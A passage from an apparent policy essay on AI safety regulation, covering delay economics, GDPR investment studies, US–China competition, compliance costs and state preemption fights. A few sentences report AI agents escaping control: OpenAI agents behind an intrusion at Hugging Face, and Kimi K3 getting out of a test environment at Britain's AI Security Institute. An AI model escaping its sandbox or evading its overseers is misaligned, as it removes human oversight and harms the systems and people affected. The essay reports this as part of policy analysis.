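The answer is just as sensitive to the other numbers. Each of the last three rows below starts from L = 5,000 and changes one assumption.

| Case | Expected loss avoided | Is a delay costing 10 worth it? |
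|---|---|---|
| L = 1,000 | 5 | No |
| L = 5,000 | 25 | Yes |
| Chance of the loss is 0.1%, not 1% | 2.5 | No |
| People can repair four-fifths of the loss afterwards | 5 | No |
| Tests catch one case in ten, not one in two | 5 | No |

Two people can therefore agree on the logic but disagree completely about what to do. Thierer emphasises the drawbacks of delay and how much people can fix later. Andreessen treats the chance of the worst outcomes as close to zero, a claim that needs its own evidence. Safety researchers tend to estimate L to be very high because it may include millions of deaths.

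Detectability deserves more attention than it gets, and it creates difficulties for both sides. Good tests can justify a delay even when the losses at stake are fairly modest, but a pause for testing achieves little if the tests are poor, however serious the risk. Someone who believes that L is enormous and that nobody can test for it ought to ask for something stronger than testing, such as not building the model.

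Some defenders of precaution try to avoid the arithmetic by arguing that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so if its risks are infinite, its benefits may be too. To add this to the example, suppose that releasing the model now also has a 0.2% chance of preventing a disaster of the same size L, and that the delay would forfeit this chance. The break-even point rises from 2,000 to about 3,300. If the chance is 0.5%, the two effects cancel and the delay is never worthwhile, however large L is. Calling the loss infinite therefore doesn't settle whether to delay unless we also know whether the model is more likely to cause such a disaster or to prevent one.

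The strictest version of the precautionary principle forbids any activity until its proponent has proved it safe, which would rule out most new technology. Under the European Union's version, regulators weigh the disadvantages of regulating against those of not regulating, much as in the calculation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on the principle to argue that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI.

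If the developer can run most of its tests during training, the delay might sacrifice only 1 unit instead of 10, and waiting would be worthwhile for any L above 200. Even when society would do better to wait, a company may not, because it counts only the losses it would bear itself. With the original 10-unit delay, a company that would bear only 1,000 of a 5,000-unit loss expects to save just 5 units by waiting, so it releases the model.

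### Evidence from Europe's data-protection law

The best studies of the costs of technology regulation are about privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became enforceable on 25 May 2018. It requires companies that handle personal data to get informed consent to collect it, answer individuals' requests within a month and report breaches promptly. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 4% of their global revenue.

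Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared the change in EU start-up funding after May 2018 with the change in the United States over the same period. This method is called difference-in-differences. If funding in both markets would otherwise have moved in parallel, the difference between the two changes is the effect of GDPR. Their data covered 21,726 funding deals between July 2017 and September 2018.

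European start-ups got 17.6% fewer deals a week relative to American ones, and the average deal raised 39.6% less money. The effect was especially clear among companies up to three years old. From this, the economists roughly estimated that those young firms would create between 3,604 and 29,819 fewer jobs.

The study covers only about four months after the law took effect, when nobody yet knew how strictly regulators would enforce it. Some of the money may also have moved from Europe to America, in which case the comparison counted it twice, as a European loss and an American gain. The later journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, added a comparison with the rest of the world and still found a decline, much of it after enforcement began in 2018 and far less after enactment in 2016. Wagman disclosed support from an outside organisation, Data Catalyst,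 which is relevant but no reason to reject the result.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a longer follow-up using data from 2014 to 2019, found more mixed results. Deals in the EU led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in American ventures. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98%, but this was not statistically significant and could easily be chance. American investors also joined more deals that Europeans led, which partly offset the fall. Distance seems to matter because a local investor can more easily find out whether a start-up complies with a new and vague law.

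Janßen, Kesler and other economists (2022) studied the GDPR's effect on products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that half as many new apps then entered the store. They also modeled how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, with and without the law. In the model, the GDPR reduced consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by about a third. But the surviving apps became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

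The app figures look much less reliable than the investment figures. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, pointed out that the study had no control group, and that Apple's app store would have been a natural one. Apple's store had no comparable drop. It went from 2.03 million apps to 1.96 million between the second and third quarters of 2018, in line with an earlier decline. Meanwhile, Google was removing old and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time. Its store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied.

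Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and thought the timing didn't fit. Kollnig and Binns replied that Janßen's team had missed the purge. Changes to Google's review and search systems might also explain some of the fall in new apps. The critics accept that the law may have made some apps unviable, but nobody can separate its effect from that of Google's changes without data that Google holds. The claim that privacy law eliminated a third of all apps should carry little weight.

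### What carries over to frontier AI

Thierer goes much further, arguing that heavy regulation "devastated" Europe's digital economy. The legal scholar Anu Bradford rejects that explanation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to a fragmented internal market, shallow capital markets, harsh treatment of failed entrepreneurs and less success in attracting foreign talent. America's largest internet companies were already well ahead before the GDPR existed.

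Some of the other side's evidence supports her. Jia and colleagues report that venture investment averaged 0.2% of output in the EU over the past decade, compared with 0.7% in the United States. They also report that the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion since 2013, while the EU has had 11. The Cato Institute essay says immigrants played a critical role in American dominance. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that where rules have held back progress, the cause was their design, not regulation itself.

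Bradford and the economists can both be right, because a law can reduce investment without being the reason one continent leads another. For AI policy, the effect of the individual law is what matters, since a legislature chooses between particular rules rather than between the European and American economies as a whole.

The finding most applicable to AI is that investors drew back when they couldn't tell what compliance would require, and the youngest companies suffered most. A vague AI law that covered every start-up building on someone else's model could well have the same effect. The safety rules now in force for frontier models reach far fewer companies than the GDPR, which applies to almost any business that handles personal data. SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, and a developer that has raised billions of dollars can pay for a safety report.

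The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data for advertising, which many start-ups relied on for income, whereas a duty to publish test results takes away no comparable source of income. However, requiring approval before release could delay a finished product for months, which the GDPR seldom did, so the European studies may understate the economic cost of pre-release approval.

These studies help to estimate the 10 units on one side of the delay calculation. They do not measure what regulation prevents, because they contain no information about the chance or size of a catastrophe or how often a test would catch one. Someone could accept all the investment findings and still support a delay if L is large enough.

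### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock try to avoid choosing between early regulation and waiting. They oppose strict rules now, but they want governments to start acquiring the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. They call this "radical optionality" because it keeps many options open.

The argument starts from the possibility that AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and could do so within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems could do. Governments will eventually oversee any technology with serious military uses, whether or not free-market writers want them to. Building a competent regulator takes years, so if officials start only when the danger is obvious, they will either be too late or write harsh and clumsy rules in a panic. Supporters of free markets therefore have their own reason to want a well-informed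 government.

Most of the proposals are about information:

- Developers would report test results and security measures to the federal government, publish less sensitive information and eventually let independent auditors check both.
- Employees could warn a federal agency about a serious danger without losing their jobs, even if their company had broken no law. SB 53 protects only certain staff who work on catastrophic risk.
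- Congress would put CAISI on a permanent legal footing, with more money and a wider mandate. Britain gives its own AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much funding.
- Government would help laboratories to protect model weights from foreign spies, and would recruit a reserve of private experts for emergencies.
- An agency, and not a statute, would define which models count as frontier models, so that the definition could change quickly.

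They also like "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event happens, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. The word "radical" refers to how much governments should spend. They argue that, given the stakes, a measure with a 95% chance of being useless may still be worth paying for if it doesn't slow innovation.

These measures may be more of a burden than claimed, but the best example given for them is persuasive. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details, but no company that the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. But audits would be more burdensome than emails, and reports about unreleased models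 would be worth stealing.

A more serious worry is that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit they cannot rule this out, and they rely on oversight by elected officials. Because of the danger of abuse, they leave wider emergency powers off their list, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The powers a government would want in a real emergency are much the same as those it could use to punish a company that refuses its demands.

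Because of that omission, an agency that learned of a dangerous model a week before its release could warn people but might not be able to stop the company, unless Congress had already passed an if-then rule or given someone the power to order a delay. *Radical Optionality* gives no threshold at which preparation should turn into regulation. It says governments should act when the need "becomes clear", and people who disagree about the risks will disagree about when that is. In the delay calculation, better testing and earlier reports raise the share of disasters that somebody catches and lower the cost of looking for them. A short delay is then worthwhile in more cases, but someone still needs the power to impose it.

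## The argument from competition with China

The delay calculation covered benefits and drawbacks within one country. Competition with China adds another drawback, because a Chinese developer can keep working while an American one waits. Proponents argue that whoever leads in AI gains a lasting strategic advantage and that safety rules slow the leader down, so the United States should not impose them.

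### How officials and companies make the case

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) quotes many officials and companies that have made this case. Announcing a 2025 Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President Vance warned a Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". President Trump's January 2025 order aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

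Companies made the same connection when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan that March. OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". Yet Anthropic later supported SB 53, which shows that a developer can worry about China and still accept a safety law.

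Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions all hold:

- Durable lead: a burst of speed from deregulation can open a gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
- Low drag: safety rules slow developers enough to matter, so removing them speeds up development appreciably.
- Net security benefit: reaching the frontier first protects a country by more than hurried, lightly governed deployment endangers it.

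He rejects all three, but his evidence is much better on the first than on the second.

### How long an American lead lasts

Supporters of the race have reasons to expect a lasting lead. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, export controls keep the best chips out of China, and customers who have built their software around one company's model find it expensive to switch.

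Abiri responds that American advantages in computing and investment didn't stop the country's lead from shrinking. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers of competing models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. The lead shrank because running and training models became much cheaper, developers published many models openly, and researchers moved between companies and countries.

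The gap was still short at the end of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it in days, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. On 3 December the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor had the highest score of any model, 368.

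The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Three releases are too few to establish a trend, though the gap appears to be shrinking. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads in open-weight models.

Other estimates are similar. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such figures depend heavily on the choice of test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks,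 because every benchmark reflects the time when it was made. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real American lead could be longer than the public one.

The best reply to Abiri is that a short lead may be enough. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a developer three months ahead at the right moment could extend its lead before anyone caught up. The record of 2024 and 2025 does not rule this out, because AI did much less of the research then. But nobody knows when that moment would come, and the leader would have to stop its rivals from copying its work.

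A lead in capability is also different from a lead in use. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that America's focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese essay on AI and global order, says the leading Chinese models can be used for a fraction of the price of comparable American ones, in some cases less than a tenth. If a country's influence comes from other countries building on its models, reaching the next frontier model a month sooner may not help much.

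### Copying and theft

Some of the catching up has depended on American models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training it on the answers of another model, in this case Anthropic's Fable. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said the company had an internal platform for large-scale distillation that switched its methods of access to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, and China has called American accusations of AI theft "groundless".

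American developers have since made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese model development. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but has delayed it. One source attributed the delay partly to those safeguards and thought new chip restrictions could push the launch into 2027.

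If that is right, the gap has been short in recent years partly because copying was easy, and the lead could last longer once companies prevent it. This weakens Abiri's argument that the lead is short-lived, but it does not support deregulation, because the companies protected their lead by restricting access to their models, and a safety law could require the same restrictions.

Theft of a model's weights is a more serious threat than distillation, which produces only an imitation of the model. A company that cuts back on security to move faster might lose its entire lead in a single theft. SB 53 requires the largest developers to address the security of unreleased weights in their safety frameworks, so at least some safety rules protect the leader's position.

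### Chip export controls are regulation too

The administration ruled out mandatory licensing for frontier models in June 2026, then introduced new export licences for chips in November. An export licence is a precautionary rule too, since the seller needs permission before the sale.

Export controls had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule, effective 19 November, to stop companies from using such "remote computing arrangements" to get round the restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other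 countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Kratsios said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. On Raschka's measure, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If Moonshot's next major release came six months after November's and no one else released a better open-weight model first, the lag would peak at about eight months. If the gap were twelve months, the lag would peak at about fourteen. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens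 Access to Chips* also described poor prospects for the industry.

Abiri doubts that chip controls produce a lasting advantage, because scarcity pushes Chinese engineers to get more from the chips they have. DeepSeek trained its breakthrough model on weaker chips that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Z.AI may be doing something similar. Days after the November rule took effect, it released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. The rule was barely two weeks old in early December, so unnamed people could only forecast its effect on Moonshot.

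A person can consistently support chip controls and oppose safety rules, because chip controls slow China while safety rules slow the United States. But supporting chip controls means accepting that governments can usefully regulate a fast-moving technology, even at a cost to American business. Nvidia expected an earlier round of restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter. Officials can also use export powers against American developers' own models.

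### Whether safety rules slow the leader

American developers often name electricity as a bottleneck. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic warned that developers might have to move overseas if the United States did not meet their energy needs. According to Zhou, in April 2026 OpenAI paused a large computing project in north-east England, where industrial electricity cost about four times as much as in the United States and a grid connection took three to eight years. Zhou also reports a widespread view in the industry that power has replaced chips as the hard limit on computing. The cases of Moonshot and Z.AI suggest that chips are still the tighter limit in China. Capital matters too, as Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of spending commitments show.

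Developers also cite regulation as an obstacle. OpenAI complained of "burdensome compliance requirements" in state laws, and said it would resume the English project when both energy costs and regulation allowed. But "regulation" covers planning permission and grid access as well as model testing. A government that wanted to speed up AI could approve power lines faster and still require developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

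Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds innovation up. Much of his evidence is a poor match for frontier AI:

- IBM reported that common standards for tracing data more than halved the time it took to clear data for use. These were standards for record-keeping, and no regulator was checking whether a model was dangerous.
- British financial start-ups raised 15% more money after joining a "regulatory sandbox", where firms test products under supervision. A sandbox makes it easier for a new firm to deal with existing rules, which says little about the effect of adding new ones.
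- A survey found that 57% of institutional investors saw clear regulation as the main spur to growth, but it asked them about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

His example from medicine helps the other side. After Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration more money and fixed deadlines, the agency's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Even a 9.9-month review would last more than three times as long as the public American lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro.

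How much safety rules slow American developers depends on the kind of rule. If the rules made American developers 5% slower and had no effect on Chinese ones, the Americans would lose about 18 days a year, and a 93-day lead would last about five years. The rules so far probably slow developers by less than that. Publishing a safety framework, for example, takes some staff time at a company with thousands of employees. But a regulator that took three months to approve each model would use up the public lead at once.

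Even then, the developer might not fall behind in research, since its staff could start on the next model during the review. Rivals also cannot distil a model that nobody outside the company can use. A delay before release therefore reduces the leader's sales and influence more than it slows its research, whereas a limit on training would slow research directly. The assumption that removing rules would speed development appreciably looks wrong for reporting and disclosure rules, but plausible for rules that impose slow approval or limit training.

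### Whether being first makes a country safer

Abiri tests the security assumption over three periods taken from Amodei's Senate testimony. In the near term, he expects cheap disinformation and cyberattacks, and argues that the main remedies for disinformation, such as labels that record where an image came from and liability for platforms, need legal force. Within a few years, AI could help many more people make biological weapons. Later, a system as capable as people might escape its developers' control, and nobody could recall it. He argues that in each period deregulation removes the tools for managing the danger, while the technology soon spreads to the rivals it was meant to provide an advantage over.

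Abiri also answers some of the better arguments for racing. One is that democracies should build the most powerful systems first so that authoritarian governments do not decide what values those systems serve. He replies that being first is of little use if others can take the system and modify it. Another is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. He thinks they mainly lack understanding, not access, and points to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to continue research on recombinant DNA under strict containment. The research flourished without a recorded public health incident.

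Fast diffusion is also a problem for Abiri's own position. If a Chinese company publishes a model as capable as America's best within about three months, an American law can keep a dangerous ability from criminals for only that long, because they can then download the model. Abiri cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that restraint can work, but that convention binds many countries, while a federal or California law does not bind a Chinese company like Moonshot.

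Proponents of the race can add that even a short lead has military value, since it worries China's state security minister. Chen Yixin wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said it used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

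These replies show that racing has real benefits and that American rules alone cannot prevent misuse for long, but not that removing the rules would make Americans safer. Three months is enough time to patch a lot of software if the developer warns defenders before releasing the model. Being ahead of China would not protect Americans from a model that escaped from an American laboratory, as the agents in July did. Competition may make such escapes more likely, since formal models of racing predict that developers who fear losing will cut back on safety.

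The security assumption is therefore most plausible when the leader also has good security and tests carefully. If those precautions take a few weeks, a country with a three-month lead can take them and stay ahead. This becomes harder as the gap narrows, and a developer that believed it was only days ahead would have to choose between taking the precautions and keeping its lead.

### China's rules and its warnings about loss of control

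The argument also depends on the claim that China would not restrain its own developers. In January 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, defended the repeal of Biden's executive order. He said the order had hampered American companies without any consideration of whether China would do the same to its own, and that China would "obviously not" do so.

China already had binding rules by then. Its measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to file their algorithms with the state, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". The assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months, according to a study that Abiri cites. Biden's order did not require American companies to wait for an assessment before release.

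Those rules mainly cover what chatbots tell the public, though, so a model can satisfy the censors and still be good at hacking. Regulators also dropped a proposal for blanket licensing from the draft, and Reuters interpreted the softer final text as a sign that Beijing wanted to support the industry. China's leaders talk about AI as a strategic contest, much as American politicians do.

China's concern with loss of control is newer. The Straits Times traces it to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework said future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Guidelines from May 2026 tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and say users should keep the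 final decision. In July Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control", and in August a senior diplomat told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

In November, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi had published a similar warning earlier that month, which the China analyst Matt Sheehan called the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post adds that some readers may take the earlier warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy,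 and that the warning does not call for slowing down.

Chinese practice also gives reasons to doubt that China will restrain itself. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, and Chinese developers keep publishing the weights of their strongest models, which no regulator can later withdraw. Still, China does have rules, and the evidence falls well short of showing that it will never restrain itself. It remains unknown whether Beijing would hold back a frontier model for safety reasons if it thought American companies would not do the same.

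An agreement between the two governments would greatly weaken the argument, which depends on one side showing restraint alone. Trump said on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting adds little detail. Each side would also need to check that the other was complying. Abiri considers this much harder than it was for nuclear weapons, because AI development takes place inside commercial data centres.

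## The argument from compliance costs and differing state laws

Many opponents of AI safety rules would object to the cost of compliance for American companies even if China had no AI industry. They argue that a small company pays nearly as much to comply with a rule as a large one, so rules protect large companies from competition. They also argue that companies pay that cost many times over when every state writes its own rules.

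Both claims have some force, but neither alone justifies having no rules. If compliance would ruin small companies, a legislature can exempt them. If differing state laws are the problem, Congress can replace them with one national law, which might be strict or lenient.

### How the burden depends on a company's size

Much of the work of compliance is the same regardless of a company's revenue. Somebody has to read the statute, write a safety plan and hire an auditor. If this costs $2 million a year, it takes 20% of revenue at a company with $10 million in revenue, but only 0.02% at one with $10 billion. The smaller company may have to raise its prices or leave the market, which would leave the larger one with less competition.

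Rules can favour large companies simply because legislators forgot about small ones. Regulatory capture is a stronger claim, that an industry has gained control of the rules, or of the agency that enforces them, and uses them for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason. Capture can also produce weak rules, since an industry that persuades Congress to block state laws and put nothing in their place has also shaped policy for its own benefit.

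The example is exaggerated because it treats the whole cost as fixed, when a developer with ten frontier models has more to test than a developer with one. But the European evidence on privacy law suggests the basic worry is sound, since investment fell most clearly in the youngest companies.

### What fifty different laws would cost

In *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January memo to Justice Department staff, Attorney General Pam Bondi quotes President Trump's complaint that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is hardest on start-ups. The burden depends on how much the laws have in common. The table extends the $2 million example, assuming that each extra state with an identical law costs only $5,000 in filing and legal checks.

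| State laws | Total yearly cost | Share of $10 million revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One law | $2 million | 20% | 0.02% |
| Fifty identical laws | $2.2 million | 22% | 0.02% |
| Fifty laws, each needing 10% new work | $11.8 million | 118% | 0.12% |
| Fifty laws with no work in common | $100 million | 1,000% | 1% |

Complying with fifty identical state laws costs little more than complying with one. But if even a tenth of the work has to be redone for each additional state, the total is almost six times the cost of complying with a single law, and more than the small company's entire revenue.

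Laws can differ without conflicting. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a developer that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. When laws differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere and pay for compliance roughly once. This doesn't work if one state requires records that another forbids the company to keep, and the company still has to duplicate work if two states require the same facts on different forms.

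Talk of fifty different sets of state rules is also misleading for frontier models. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but most bills never pass, and few of those that passed concerned testing the most capable models. Differing state laws are a more realistic problem for a start-up that sells hiring software in every state, because many more states have laws or bills on automated decisions, chatbots and personal data.

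### Andreessen Horowitz and Sacks on small companies

Andreessen Horowitz lobbies on behalf of start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". In his 2023 essay for the firm, Marc Andreessen made the capture argument with an old story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling illegal liquor. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals.

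In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. A company with OpenAI's money could meet licensing requirements that a new competitor might not be able to.

A law that required developers to monitor users or switch a model off would also effectively ban open-weight models. Small companies would suffer even if the law exempted them, because many build on weights that somebody else has published. They would have to buy access from a large developer that keeps its weights private. This is a good objection to rules that require control after release, but it has little force against a duty to publish a safety framework or test results, which a developer can release along with the weights.

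In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, explained why he was afraid of where AI was heading. Sacks also held Anthropic principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

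Dario Amodei replied in a public statement a week later, saying that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He pointed out that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its main requirements, a provision Anthropic had favoured. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense for the company.

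Amodei has the stronger argument about whom a law covers, which outsiders can check even though they can't check Anthropic's motives. One version of Sacks's charge still holds. Anthropic already spends a good deal on safety testing, so a law that requires testing would add less to its costs than to those of a rival that had been skipping the tests. But the rivals that would lose from this are companies like Meta and xAI, not start-ups. Any company that takes a precaution early also gains when a law requires others to take it, whether or not the precaution is worth having.

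### Laws that exempt small developers

A $2 million cost would be 0.4% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also sets duties that vary with the developer's size. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, as saying that it covers only "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models.

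Unlike SB 53, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. It applied to companies that built AI systems for those decisions and to businesses that used them, with only partial relief for small businesses. The compliance-cost argument was much stronger against Colorado's law than it is against SB 53. People who use "state AI laws" to mean both are applying evidence about one to the other.

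Exemptions also have drawbacks. A company with revenue just under the threshold has a reason to stay there, or to sell itself to a larger one. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A small developer could train a very capable model cheaply by distillation, and a revenue test would exempt it from the main duties. A single threshold will not let legislators fully protect small competitors and also cover every dangerous model.

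### Where the industry's money has gone

Apart from Anthropic, large developers have mostly lobbied against state safety rules. One would expect them to lobby for the rules if the rules mainly protected large developers. OpenAI and Google sought relief from state laws, and several trade groups opposed SB 53. By the end of 2025, a "powerful coalition of tech companies" was pressing Congress to block state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

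Election spending shows a similar split among super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

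In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a non-profit linked to Public First. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the non-profit opposes "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

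The two networks are closer on policy than their attack ads suggest. Both support some safeguards, such as protections for children online, and they differ most over preemption, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Their positions on preemption are not complete opposites.

Their largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. (Sledge counts a slightly lower total of $21.3 million from election filings.) Bores lost, but the result is hard to read as a victory for money or for deregulation, because his supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

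Leading the Future's model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward those who did not. The approach has worked less well for AI. The advertisements seldom mentioned AI regulation. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that called a Republican candidate a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. Sledge found that by late October the AI networks had put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

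Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Leading the Future's largest general election bet, $4.8 million on a Senate seat in South Carolina, failed. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

OpenAI's president and its investors are funding efforts to loosen AI rules, and Anthropic is funding efforts to tighten them. This does not fit a simple story of capture in which large developers buy strict rules to keep out small ones. Both sides may be sincere, and both may also be protecting their business. Since large companies with money at stake are trying to influence the law in both directions, someone who worries about capture has as much reason to distrust a preemption bill as a safety bill.

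### The fight over preemption, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the provision. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

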